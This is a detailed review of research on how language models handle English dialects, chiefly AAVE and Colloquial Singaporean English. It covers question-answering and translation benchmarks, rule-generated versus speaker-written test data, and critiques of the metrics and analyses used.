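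The mismatch between a dialect question and a Standard English passage might explain part of the loss, since these models depend heavily on matching words. Ziems and colleagues therefore tested models on Spider, a task in which the model turns a question into a database query and has no passage to read. For T5-3b, a model with about 3 billion parameters, the share of queries that returned the right result fell from 75.6% on Standard English to 66.9% on AAVE and 64.9% on CSE. They conclude that the mismatch with the passage cannot be the only cause. Translation systems also scored lower on the converted text.

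### Why errors carry over to later questions

A CoQA question often makes no sense on its own. In the conversation about the visitors, the next two questions are "How many?" and "Who?" Reddy and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the questions depend in some way on earlier turns. On 300 questions of one or two words, people scored 19.9 F1 without any of the conversation, 79.8 with the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with all of it.

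The models get the earlier turns in the same way. Ziems and colleagues followed the set-up of Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, which joins all the earlier questions and answers to the current question before the model reads the passage. For the fifth question of a conversation, the input is

Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, Q₃, A₃, Q₄, A₄, Q₅

followed by the passage. If the rules change Q₃, the changed version is still in the input when the model gets to Q₅. "How many?" leaves most rules nothing to work on, but the model can still get it wrong because it misread the question about visitors. Ziems and colleagues found such failures on questions that no rule had touched.

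Under CoQA's standard scoring, a model answering Q₅ sees the reference answers A₁ to A₄ in place of its own earlier replies. Assuming that Ziems and colleagues kept to this practice, a wrong answer to Q₃ could not mislead the model at Q₅, and only the wording of the earlier questions could. A chatbot has no reference answers, so its own mistakes stay in the conversation, and errors could carry over more in use than in this test.

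### Why the loss on CSE is the largest

Ziems and colleagues suggest that missing prepositions and the relativiser "one", neither of which is an inflection, may account for most of the extra loss on CSE. They base this on the sample of 30 errors and don't give a count. The paper's rule numbers are also inconsistent here. It labels "one" as rule 216, but its own tables list 216 as the rule that turns "going to town" into "going town". It labels the missing prepositions as rule 198, which drops a preposition only at the end of a relative clause ("the swing that we used to sit on"). It is therefore unclear whether the researchers meant rule 198, rule 216 or both.

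The CSE conversion changes inflections at the same time, leaving every regular past-tense verb unmarked. To find out how many errors each rule causes, researchers would have to apply one rule at a time and count the new errors, which Ziems and colleagues recommend for future work. They had already done this for AAVE in *VALUE*, the 2022 predecessor of Multi-VALUE. VALUE has rules for 11 AAVE features, such as the bare present verb, dropped auxiliaries and double negatives, and a list of AAVE words and spellings. On MultiNLI, the inflection rule turned 2.88% of RoBERTa's correct decisions into errors, compared with 4.20% for dropped auxiliaries and 6.88% for double negatives.

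Nobody ran this analysis on CoQA, so it is unknown how much of the 5 to 6 points lost on AAVE and the 13 to 16 lost on CSE is due to inflection.

### How far native speakers checked the rules

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 native speakers of ten varieties through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, and screened them with a questionnaire about their dialect. The speakers saw about 19,000 converted sentences beside the Standard English originals, with the changes highlighted, and marked any change that seemed ungrammatical. Ziems and colleagues report that for each of the 92 rules with at least five examples, a majority accepted more than 81% of the changes. For 55 of those rules, a majority accepted every change.

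The speakers included 29 of Chicano English, 13 of Colloquial American English and 11 of Indian English, but only one of urban AAVE and none of CSE. The design called for three judges per change, so one AAVE speaker was not enough. A rule could also pass if speakers of another variety accepted it. Seven of the nine rules in the two conversions above have acceptance scores, but for CSE those scores come from speakers of other varieties. The two without a score are "been" for AAVE and "one" for CSE, which is one of the two changes that Ziems and colleagues blame for the loss on CSE.

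Rules that work well individually can still produce a bad question together. If a question has four changes and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81% (0.95⁴). This probably explains some of the results when speakers of Chicano and Indian English checked whole CoQA questions. They could reject a question, remove the errors or write their own version.

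| | Chicano English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the rules changed, out of 7,983 | 1,726 | 6,825 |
| Conversions that speakers accepted | 82.7% | 66.1% |
| BERT's F1, rule-generated questions | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| BERT's F1, speaker-checked questions | 76.7 | 72.3 |
| RoBERTa's F1, rule-generated questions | 81.5 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa's F1, speaker-checked questions | 81.6 | 77.7 |

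Speakers rejected about a third of the Indian English conversions. For Chicano English, where the rules change little, scores on the rule-generated questions and the checked ones were almost the same. For Indian English, Ziems and colleagues say that the rules slightly overestimate the drop. BERT lost 6.4 points on the rule-generated questions and 4.9 on the checked ones, a difference of only 1.5 points but an overestimate of about 30%. For RoBERTa, the overestimate was nearly 40%.

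The checked questions may still contain more dialect features than speakers would use, because the checkers started from the rules' output and changed only what they considered ungrammatical. Ziems and colleagues describe their conversions as an upper bound on how densely the features occur, and their scores as a lower bound on how well a model would do. The lower bound is not guaranteed, though, since real CSE questions also contain particles, loanwords and spellings that the rules leave out.

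CoQA has no speaker-checked questions in AAVE or CSE. *VALUE* has checked AAVE sets for seven other tasks, which AAVE speakers in Atlanta edited or rewrote. On one of these tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, RoBERTa scored 92.8% in Standard English, 91.4% on rule-generated AAVE and 91.2% on the checked set. The rules didn't overstate the loss on this task, although the checked set is smaller and contains different examples. There is no similar check for the CSE rules, which produced the largest losses and probably had the most room for error because they made so many changes per question.

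*DialectLLM* (2026), which describes a method for generating dialogue in dialect, raises the same concern about density. It reports that rules based on eWAVE often exaggerate a dialect's features and miss the context in which speakers use them. Ziems and colleagues also note that linguists' spellings of spoken forms can "look wrong" to people who write the dialect.

### What training on rule-generated dialect recovers

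The same rules can produce training data. Ziems and colleagues converted the CoQA training questions into one dialect at a time and fine-tuned a fresh model on each version. They also made a mixed version that draws on the features of all the dialects. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores on the rule-generated test questions:

| Training questions | Tested on Standard English | Tested on AAVE | Tested on CSE |
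|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 81.8 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| AAVE | 81.6 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Indian English | 81.1 | 79.2 | 67.2 |
| CSE | 81.5 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
| Mixed | 80.6 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Training on the test dialect recovered 4.5 of the 5.2 points lost on AAVE and 11.4 of the 13 lost on CSE, and lowered Standard English scores by at most 0.3 points. For BERT, it recovered 4.1 of 6 points on AAVE and 13.2 of 15.7 on CSE, but lowered Standard English scores by 1.1 and 1.5 points, respectively.

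A model trained on AAVE did almost no better on CSE than one trained on Standard English, and a model trained on Indian English did worse. This would be expected if the CSE losses come from features that the other dialects lack, such as the relativiser "one". Mixed training removes the need to know each user's dialect in advance, but it lowered RoBERTa's score on Standard English by a statistically significant 1.2 points.

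These recoveries are partly a product of the test, because the same rules generated the training and test questions. A model can learn to undo "The man John call one" without becoming better at reading what Singaporeans write. The Indian English questions checked by speakers are a harder test. On these, training on rule-generated Indian English raised BERT's score from 72.3 to 75.1 and RoBERTa's from 77.7 to 80.5. Both gained 2.8 points, compared with more than 4 on the rule-generated questions. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore remained after the speakers' corrections, though the checked Indian English questions stay fairly close to the rules. There is no comparable figure for AAVE or CSE.

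### Later uses of the rules

*DADA* (2023) trains a separate adapter, a small add-on network, for each rule and lets the model combine them for each sentence. For AAVE, the training sets ranged from about 25,000 examples for "got" in place of "have" to 332,000 for vocabulary. HyperLoRA, another method that the value-nlp project lists, is designed to adapt a model to dialects it was not trained on.

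Researchers have also used Multi-VALUE to test large language models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to standard question sets, then tests individual grammar rules. The researchers caution that people may not type the features they use in speech, and that the rules leave out the typing errors real users make. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends Multi-VALUE as one option, though an imperfect one, for auditors who need to ask a chatbot questions in several dialects.

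*A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (2025) covers all 50 varieties. The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on privacy policy questions, first having a language model translate each dialect question into Standard English. They read more than 500 of these translations and found no invented content. Because the questions came from Multi-VALUE, the model was mostly reversing known rules, which is easier than working out what an AAVE or CSE speaker meant.

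## Translation from rule-generated and natural dialect text

Ziems and colleagues also used Multi-VALUE to test translation, converting English news sentences into dialect by rule before a system translated them. The smaller of two Meta models lost 23% of its BLEU score on AAVE and 44% on CSE when translating into German. Tests on text that dialect speakers wrote are smaller and mostly involve translating into Standard English. In these tests, models misidentify who did what, sometimes because a verb has no ending.

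### NLLB on converted news sentences

NLLB (No Language Left Behind) is a family of Meta models that translate between about 200 languages. Ziems and colleagues tested versions with 615 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both are distilled, meaning that Meta trained them to imitate the same larger model. The test sentences came from WMT19, a 2019 translation competition. The researchers put the English sentences into dialect and left the human translations unchanged, which imitates someone typing dialect into a translation app.

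The table shows BLEU, with relative decreases in brackets.

| Target language | Parameters | Standard English | AAVE | CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 615M | 39.6 | 30.5 (23.0%) | 22.3 (43.7%) |
| German | 1.3B | 42.6 | 34.2 (19.7%) | 25.3 (40.6%) |
| Russian | 615M | 27.8 | 21.7 (21.9%) | 17.2 (38.1%) |
| Russian | 1.3B | 31.7 | 25.3 (20.2%) | 20.3 (36.0%) |
| Gujarati | 615M | 21.7 | 17.2 (20.7%) | 13.4 (38.2%) |
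| Gujarati | 1.3B | 24.0 | 19.7 (17.9%) | 15.5 (35.4%) |
| Chinese | 615M | 22.5 | 19.8 (12.0%) | 17.0 (24.4%) |
| Chinese | 1.3B | 23.2 | 19.8 (14.7%) | 17.8 (23.3%) |

Ziems and colleagues point out that the gap between Standard English and the dialects is smaller in the larger model for German, Russian and Gujarati, and suggest that compressing a model may hurt dialects more than Standard English. The gap is smaller as a percentage but mostly not in points. On CSE, both models lose 17.3 points when translating into German, and the larger one loses slightly more than the smaller when translating into Russian (11.4 against 10.6) and Gujarati (8.5 against 8.3). For these three languages, the larger model improves on the smaller one by similar amounts on Standard English and on dialect, so a similar loss is a smaller percentage of its higher Standard English score. It does no better than the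 smaller model at translating AAVE into Chinese. Its score for translating CSE into German is still 14 points below the smaller model's score for Standard English.

### Why German suffers more than Chinese

Ziems and colleagues propose that the loss is larger when the target language is structurally closer to English, and they say Gujarati syntax is closer to English than Chinese syntax is. They use Gujarati to reject a simpler explanation, that a model loses the most in the languages it translates best. The smaller model starts from almost the same score in Gujarati (21.7) as in Chinese (22.5), but on CSE it loses 38% in Gujarati and 24% in Chinese, which does count against the simpler explanation.

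This last step is doubtful. In word order, at least, Chinese is closer to English than Gujarati is. The basic order in both Chinese and English is subject, verb, object, whereas a Gujarati sentence normally ends with its verb and puts words like "in" and "on" after the noun. The ranking also covers only four languages, with almost no difference between Gujarati and Russian. Averaged over all five dialects in the test, the smaller model lost 23% in German, 21% in Gujarati, 20% in Russian and 13% in Chinese, so Chinese is the only outlier to explain. (The paper's own averages are lower because they include the Standard English score.)

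Verbs change form for tense in English, German, Russian and Gujarati, but not in Chinese. In the constructed example "The minister visited the factory", the CSE rules turn "visited" into "visit". A German translation must use either "besucht" (present) or "besuchte" (past), and if the model picks the present, it loses the match on that word and on every longer sequence that contains it. The Chinese verb is the same in both cases, though a translator might add a particle to show completion. This would explain why the loss in Chinese is smaller.

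The pattern fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it either. An easy test would be to apply only the tense rules and translate the result into all four languages. BLEU for Chinese also normally counts characters rather than words, so a 24% loss in Chinese and a 44% loss in German are not quite comparable.

### What the scores cannot show

As in the CoQA test, the converted sentences differ from Standard English in much more than inflection. Ziems and colleagues published no translation scores for individual rules, so the 17-point drop for CSE in German could come mostly from tense, mostly from word order, or from a fairly even mixture.

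The reference translations are a second problem, because translators made them from the Standard English originals. They are fairer here than they were for Morpheus, since the rules are meant to preserve meaning, but they become unfair when a rule removes information. News sentences often lack a word like "yesterday" to mark the past, so a reader could reasonably take "The minister visit the factory" as a present-tense headline. BLEU penalizes a translation based on that reading as heavily as a real error.

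No one has published a speaker-checked version of the translation sentences, and people don't usually write news in CSE or AAVE. *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark that compares its own dialect text with Multi-VALUE's, prints some of the worse results of the AAVE rules, including "All social mediums applications containing chat features are softwares" and a sentence in which red fruits "are containing some Vitamin C". *EnDive* chose these examples to favor its own method, so they don't show how common such sentences are. But mistranslating a phrase like "social mediums applications" is not evidence that a system fails AAVE speakers.

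In other respects, rule-generated text is too easy. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a model that represents each text as a list of numbers to measure how similar dialect sentences are to their Standard English counterparts, with 1 as identical. Questions converted by Multi-VALUE scored above 0.98 in all five dialects, including AAVE and CSE. Tweets by AAVE speakers scored 0.92 against human rewrites, lower than the same kind of tweets with random letters swapped (about 0.96). The questions and tweets are different kinds of text, but the gap would be expected if speakers change vocabulary and spelling and the rules don't.

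### CSE text messages into Standard English

Ng and Chan (2024), in *What talking you?*, took 300 messages of more than 20 words from a collection of Singaporean text messages. Three native speakers translated them into formal English, changing as little as possible, and checked one another's work. Five small open models, with about 2 to 14 billion parameters, then did the same task. Each model was first asked which languages the message contained, and was then given its own answer as a hint for the translation.

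Ng and Chan scored the results with BLEU and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words and so gives credit for paraphrase. They also scored the untranslated CSE messages against the human translations.

| Text scored against the human translation | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The CSE message, untranslated | 43.6 | 0.925 |
| Gemma-2 | 36.3 | 0.931 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 30.0 | 0.927 |
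| Mistral-7B | 28.0 | 0.919 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 23.0 | 0.911 |
| Phi-3.1 | 13.0 | 0.888 |

The untranslated CSE text gets a higher BLEU score than any model's output. This reflects the metric more than the models, since CSE and Standard English share most of their words and the translators kept their changes to a minimum. BERTScore ranks two models slightly above the untranslated text, but Ng and Chan note that the model behind BERTScore does not recognize many of the non-English words. Neither metric reliably shows whether a reader would understand the intended message.

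Ng and Chan print a message that LLaMA-3.1 mistranslated: "haha bo pian other slot kana book very fast le lol". "Bo pian" is Hokkien for having no choice, and "kana", from Malay, marks a passive, so the writer means that the other slots were booked up quickly. LLaMA-3.1 wrote "I managed to book it really quickly", which reverses the outcome. Standard English marks the passive with both "were" and the ending of "booked", but CSE leaves the verb bare and marks the passive only with "kana", so a model that misses that word has no other marker to rely on.

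In another message, a student describes the plan for the first day of school and adds "surely bring us tour ard e sch one". The organisers will show everyone around, and the writer is not looking forward to it. The sentence has no subject and its verb has no tense. In Standard English, such a sentence is a command, and Qwen-2.5 translated it as one ("be sure to give us a tour"). In LLaMA-3.1's translation, the writer gives the tour ("I'll definitely give you a tour"). Phi wrote a formal letter beginning "Dear Sir/Madam", asking for transport and accommodation.

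Even the human reference translation of this message gets the date wrong. The student wrote Monday 4 August, but the reference gives the 5th, so models that kept the correct date lose points.

Tense causes a different problem, because a message doesn't always show when something happened. "I go down eat" can mean that the writer is on the way to eat or has already been, and Ng and Chan say that only the surrounding conversation can show which. Other messages do make the tense clear. One player of a video game writes that he "just solo-ed" a level, and then "suddenly one hobgoblin appear behind me i got shock". "Solo-ed" has a past ending on a word that isn't normally a verb, "appear" has no past ending, and "got" is past. Linguists find the same mixture in CSE speech, and a translator who reads the whole sentence will put all of it in the past. Testing models on single messages, as Ng and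 Chan did, therefore makes the task harder than it would be for a translation tool with access to the whole chat.

### Systems built for CSE

The models in that test had no special training in CSE. Several groups in Singapore and elsewhere have since built systems or data for translating it, though the first training sets were very small. *Disentangling Singlish Discourse Particles with Task-Driven Representation* (2024) describes a translation model trained on 400 Reddit and forum posts that the researchers, who were native speakers, had translated into English. Ng and Chan report that the model's translations were inaccurate.

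Liang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected about 105,000 informal sentences for *Colloquial Singaporean English Style Transfer with Fine-Grained Explainable Control* and used GPT-4o mini to label what made each one informal. The model marked syntax, which includes agreement and word order, in 84% of the sentences and borrowed words in 39%. There was no separate label for inflection. DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, supported the work.

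Their system assigns each kind of difference to a separate copy of a language model. One copy handles syntax, another loanwords, and a third particles such as "lah", and a final step merges their proposals. Their examples include changing "until it is damage" to "until it is damaged" and adding the missing "are" to "your roller blinds from which company?" Tan and Mycock found that CSE speakers accept a missing copula most readily before a prepositional phrase, such as "from which company".

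Liang and colleagues then had three students compare 50 of the system's outputs with those of an earlier prompting method. The students preferred the new system's style 55% of the time and the older method's 10% of the time, with ties for the rest. For preserving the content, they preferred each method 32% of the time. Splitting the task between specialists therefore made the English more formal but no more faithful to the post. The choice of model had a larger effect than splitting the task on the overlap of single words with the reference (the first component of BLEU). Splitting the task raised this score from 51 to 55 with ChatGPT, and replacing ChatGPT with Mistral Large raised it to 63.

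Two datasets from May 2026 may allow better tests. Kumar, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Singlish to English Translation with Precision*, call translation from CSE "largely underexplored". They trained a model that uses the language of each word as a clue, and report that it beats their baseline on two test sets. Bojic, Ravaut and colleagues (2026), in *CoachLah*, recorded almost 160 hours of health coaching during a clinical trial in Singapore, with 51 clients and four professional coaches. The 36,852 transcribed utterances come with English translations, and the researchers fine-tuned models such as Gemma-2-9B on them. Because these are whole conversations, a system could use an earlier turn to work out whether "I go down eat" refers to the past. It is also easier to see why tense errors matter here than in text messages, because a coach needs to know whether a client has exercised or is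 about to.

### CSE into Chinese, Malay and Tamil

The closest thing to a public-sector CSE translation system is a research pipeline from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which residents cannot use. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) translates CSE posts, many of them abusive, into Singapore's three official languages other than English. The translations had to stay as rude as the originals because they were meant to support content moderation.

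Volunteers from public-sector organisations first agreed on translations of 20 sentences, choosing among machine versions and writing their own when none was suitable. Ge and colleagues used the most relevant of these as examples in the prompt. They picked GPT-4o mini from four candidate models and had university students rate 200 of its translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The students also rated the 20 agreed translations.

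| Target language | Raters | GPT-4o mini | Agreed translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 2 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

Malay was level and Chinese was close behind. Tamil did poorly, and even the agreed Tamil translations scored only 3.30. Ge and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of raters, some of whom were strict throughout, and to the distance between the languages. CSE has many Hokkien and Malay words with no direct Tamil equivalent. The raters complained mainly about tone, because insults were softened and slang was replaced by polite forms.

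Grammar might be part of the explanation as well. Chinese and Malay verbs don't change for tense, so a bare CSE verb can be translated into either language without adding tense. Tamil verbs mark tense and agree with their subject, but CSE often omits both the tense and the subject. The same divide appears in the NLLB scores, where Chinese lost least. The ratings cannot confirm this explanation because Malay and Tamil had only two raters each and errors were not broken down by grammar.

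Ge and colleagues used two automatic scores to choose a model, and only one of them agrees with the human ratings. The first compares the translation directly with the CSE original. For GPT-4o mini, it ranked the languages in the same order as the raters did, with Malay at 72.8, Chinese at 69.5 and Tamil at 29.5. The second translates the output back into CSE and compares the result with the original. It ranked Tamil highest (80.5, against 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese), while the human raters ranked Tamil last. The automatic scores came from the 20 sentences and the ratings mostly from the larger sample, which may account for some of the conflict. But the second score can also miss errors, because a model that tones down an insult in Tamil can probably restore it in CSE by guessing what such a post would say.

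### AAVE in speakers' own words

The best evidence on AAVE comes from an older paper, *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023). It uses 346 short texts from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, focus groups and the CORAAL interviews. Four annotators who speak AAVE rewrote the texts in Standard English. Models including ChatGPT and GPT-4 then translated the originals into Standard English and the rewrites into AAVE. The annotators rated a sample of 100 texts, but none that they had rewritten themselves.

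The models wrote Standard English more naturally than AAVE, but they preserved meaning and tone less well when reading AAVE than when writing it. They also removed swear words, which could have caused this gap, so Deas and colleagues looked separately at texts without any and still found the gap.

By the researchers' own reading of the output, the models coped with "ain't", double negatives and habitual "be". That is reassuring for habitual "be", though they gave no counts. Other forms went wrong:

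| AAVE text | Annotators' version | Model's version | Form behind the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It used to be broken controllers | There used to be broken controllers | It used to be that controllers would break (GPT-4) | "it" where Standard English has "there" |
| been wilding since a juvi | I was wild since I was a juvenile | I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention (ChatGPT) | "been" for the remote past |

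None of the models got the first form right. In the second, ChatGPT treated "been" as the Standard English "have been" and also misinterpreted a word for a young person as a detention centre. Strictly speaking, neither error comes from an inflection, because the words look standard but mean something else.

Translating into Standard English is a lenient test because a system can copy a phrase without interpreting it. Flan-T5, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, left "he faded", meaning "he's high", unchanged. A translation into French or Spanish would have required the model to choose a meaning.

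No published study appears to measure how well any system translates speaker-written AAVE into another language. The tweets Yang used are paired only with Standard English rewrites, and *AAVENUE* (2024) uses GPT-4o mini to translate Standard English into AAVE. NLLB's scores on converted news are the nearest substitute, but they have all the faults described above.

A proper test would need little new material. Deas and colleagues' 346 texts already have Standard English versions written by AAVE speakers. Bilingual AAVE speakers could translate the originals into, for example, Spanish, and a system would then translate both English versions. Since both versions mean the same thing, the same Spanish reference would be fair to both, which was not true of the sentences that Morpheus altered. Where the two outputs disagree, raters could decide which one matches what the speaker meant.

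## Which grammar rules cost language models correct answers, 2025

The CoQA and translation tests applied all of a dialect's rules at once, so they could not show which rules lowered performance. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied Multi-VALUE's rules one at a time and tested three language models on the resulting questions. The rules that lowered accuracy most add, replace or delete whole words. Optional plural marking, which changes only an inflection, lowered accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 20%, but that figure depends heavily on which questions the researchers counted.

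### Overall losses

Pan and colleagues used three sets of multiple-choice questions. BoolQ has 9,427 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has 11,679 science exam questions, and MMLU has 14,042 questions on 57 subjects from accounting to religion. They converted the questions into AAVE, CSE and four other varieties (Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Southern English) and left the answer options and supporting text in Standard English. After they removed questions that Multi-VALUE could not process, 32,667 remained.

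The models were two open models, Gemma 2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B (about 7 billion), and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the change from Standard English in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Standard English | 71.3 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
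| BoolQ, AAVE | 67.7 (−3.6) | 82.6 (−2.8) | 85.8 (−1.9) |
| BoolQ, CSE | 66.5 (−4.8) | 79.8 (−5.6) | 84.6 (−3.1) |
| SciQ, Standard English | 94.3 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| SciQ, AAVE | 93.3 (−1.0) | 96.1 (−0.5) | 97.0 (−0.7) |
| SciQ, CSE | 91.7 (−2.6) | 94.7 (−1.9) | 96.1 (−1.6) |
| MMLU, Standard English | 34.1 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| MMLU, AAVE | 34.2 (+0.1) | 59.5 (−1.8) | 69.2 (−2.3) |
| MMLU, CSE | 34.1 (0.0) | 58.5 (−2.8) | 68.7 (−2.8) |

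These losses are much smaller than those on CoQA, where RoBERTa lost 5 points on AAVE and 13 on CSE. The difference may be due to the test format rather than better models, because here the model only has to choose between given options and no earlier turns can mislead it.

Pan and colleagues measured how unusual the converted questions were by calculating their perplexity under a model trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Average perplexity for BoolQ rose from 399 in Standard English to 803 in AAVE and 5,110 in CSE. Losses were also larger in CSE than in AAVE, but the three models lost only 3 to 6 points in CSE despite the roughly thirteenfold rise in perplexity.

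The published score changes are misleading for varieties whose rules leave many questions unchanged, because the researchers compared the score on altered questions with the Standard English score on all questions. This makes little difference for AAVE and CSE, where the rules altered at least 95% of the questions. For Chicano English, the rules altered only 58% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points. On the altered questions alone, its score fell about 1 point, from 66.5% to 65.4%.

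### Where the 20% comes from

The abstract's figure comes from a second analysis, which covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English. On those questions, Gemma 2B lost 15.6 points on MMLU in AAVE and 21.6 in CSE, although its score on all questions rose by 0.1 points in AAVE and did not change in CSE.

Both results are correct, because the second analysis leaves out questions that a model got wrong in Standard English and right in dialect. The published percentages and question counts are enough to estimate how many there were. The rules changed 11,182 MMLU questions for AAVE, and Gemma 2B had answered 3,808 of those correctly in Standard English. In AAVE, it still answered 84.4% of these correctly, or about 3,214, and got about 594 wrong. It answered 34.2% of all 11,182 correctly in AAVE, or about 3,824, so about 610 of its correct answers must have been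 to questions it got wrong in Standard English.

| Model and questions | Lost in dialect | Gained in dialect | Change on the subset | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MMLU, AAVE | 590 | 610 | −15.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU, CSE | 850 | 860 | −21.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ, AAVE | 400 | 220 | −5.0 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ, CSE | 630 | 340 | −7.7 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU, CSE | 930 | 600 | −11.2 | −2.8 |

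Lucky guesses explain much of the drop in accuracy on questions a model first answered correctly. Suppose a model can reliably answer 12 of 100 MMLU questions and guesses at random among the four options on the other 88. It will get about 22 of those right, for a total of 34, which is Gemma 2B's score. If every question is then reworded without changing its meaning, and the model guesses again on those 88, its total is still about 34. But of the 34 questions it first got right, it keeps the 12 reliable ones and only about a quarter of the 22 lucky guesses. Accuracy on those 34 falls by nearly half, even though the new wording is no harder.

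Gemma 2B's actual losses are smaller than that because its choices are not purely random. A slight tendency to choose one option often persists when the wording changes. Better models guess less, so the selection effect is also weaker for them. GPT-4o-mini lost nearly twice as many BoolQ answers in AAVE as it gained, so the dialect questions were harder for that model, by about 2 points rather than 5.

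Pan and colleagues justify the subset by arguing that it shows a clear gap in service, where a model can answer a question in Standard English but not in dialect. That loss is real for the person asking. But a fair comparison would need a control, such as the same questions paraphrased in Standard English, to show how many answers change with any rewording, and they did not run one. The rule-by-rule losses for AAVE in *VALUE* have the same problem because they also leave out the gains.

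*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) reports both loss of accuracy and the rate of "harmful flips", which are different measures. Ten models lost 2.82% accuracy on average across six dialect groups, and the central dialects had the highest average rate of harmful flips, at 6.54%.

### One rule at a time

For the rule-by-rule test, Pan and colleagues took the rules that Multi-VALUE always applies in at least one of the six varieties, which are those with an A in eWAVE. The procedure was:

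1. Apply a single rule to all three question sets, every time the grammatical pattern occurs.
2. Keep only the questions that the rule changed.
3. Compare the models' accuracy on those questions with their accuracy on the originals.
4. Check the difference with McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers lost with the number gained.

The comparison avoids the selection effect because it includes gains as well as losses. The researchers list 19 rules that significantly lowered accuracy (20 according to their text). The table shows 11 of them, all of which Multi-VALUE always applies in AAVE, CSE or both. The last column spreads each loss over all 32,667 questions to account for how often the rule applies.

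| Rule | Variety | Questions changed | Loss on those questions | Loss over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it" for "there" | AAVE, CSE | 1,629 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| tag "can or not?" | CSE | 3,759 | 3.01 | 0.35 |
| passive with "give" | CSE | 895 | 2.68 | 0.07 |
| fixed tag such as "isn't it?" | CSE | 3,759 | 2.25 | 0.26 |
| "y'all" for "you" | AAVE | 1,377 | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| missing preposition | CSE | 28,036 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
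| "ain't" for "isn't" | AAVE | 882 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| missing copula before a noun | AAVE, CSE | 5,911 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| relativiser "one" | CSE | 21,879 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| missing auxiliary in yes/no questions | CSE | 12,960 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| optional plural marking | CSE | 16,804 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Using "it" for "there" causes the largest drop per question, 3.11 points, but changes only 5% of the questions. Dropping prepositions has by far the largest effect on CSE because it lowers scores by 1.22 points and changes 86% of the questions. This fits the guess by Ziems and colleagues that missing prepositions and "one" account for much of the extra loss on CSE in CoQA.

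Pan and colleagues also claim in their abstract that three rules ("it" for "there", the missing copula and "y'all") can explain most of the loss in several dialects, but this holds only for questions that contain the relevant pattern. For each rule, they took the questions that it changes and that a model had answered correctly before the change, and compared the loss from that rule with the loss from the full dialect. The single rule accounted for at least 45% of the loss, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects. Together, the three rules can change at most 27% of all questions. Over the full set, they account for a loss of about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the average loss on AAVE across the three models, which was about 1.4 points.

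Applying a rule every time also overstates its effect in real use. Green, in *African American English/Predicative noun phrases*, describes the AAVE copula before a noun as variable and gives both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher". If a speaker drops the copula half the time, the loss would average about half of the 0.96 points.

### A difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid

Pan and colleagues give examples of GPT-4o-mini's changed answers. The model correctly answered "no" to the BoolQ question "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". When the rule for existential "it" changed the question to "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", the model answered "yes".

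The two questions mean the same thing in AAVE, but in Standard English "it" normally refers to something already mentioned. The model probably took the new question to ask whether some fact, perhaps one in the accompanying passage, is a difference between the two roles. That reading implies that the roles differ, which favours "yes". GPT-4 made a similar mistake with "It used to be broken controllers".

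One flipped answer is weak evidence, since the model may simply have been close to undecided. Some of the other examples look more like unstable answers than misreadings:

- "can you drive with a beer in texas" changed from "no" to "yes" when "you" became "y'all", although the meaning is the same.
- In a statistics question, the answer changed from 1.88, the correct critical value for a 94% confidence interval, to 1.96, the familiar value for 95%. The conversion had changed "You need to construct" to "Y'all gotta construct", so it altered more than the pronoun that the rule is supposed to change.
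- "Alpha emission a type of what?" moved the answer from "radioactivity" to "radiation", which many readers would accept.

The copula example for BoolQ appears to be printed backwards. The "original" question is "pecans and walnuts in the same family", and the "transformed" version adds "are". Either the columns are swapped, or the more standard wording led to the wrong answer.

### The inflection rules

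No rule in the table of significant losses changes only the ending of a verb. A rule from Southern and Indian English extends the -ing form (0.33 points), but it also adds a form of "be". Two rules change only nouns: optional plural marking in CSE, and plurals such as "furnitures" in Indian English (0.29 points). All three are near the bottom of the table.

Pan and colleagues do not list the rules they tested without finding a significant loss. For some rules, the eWAVE ratings show whether the test should have included them.

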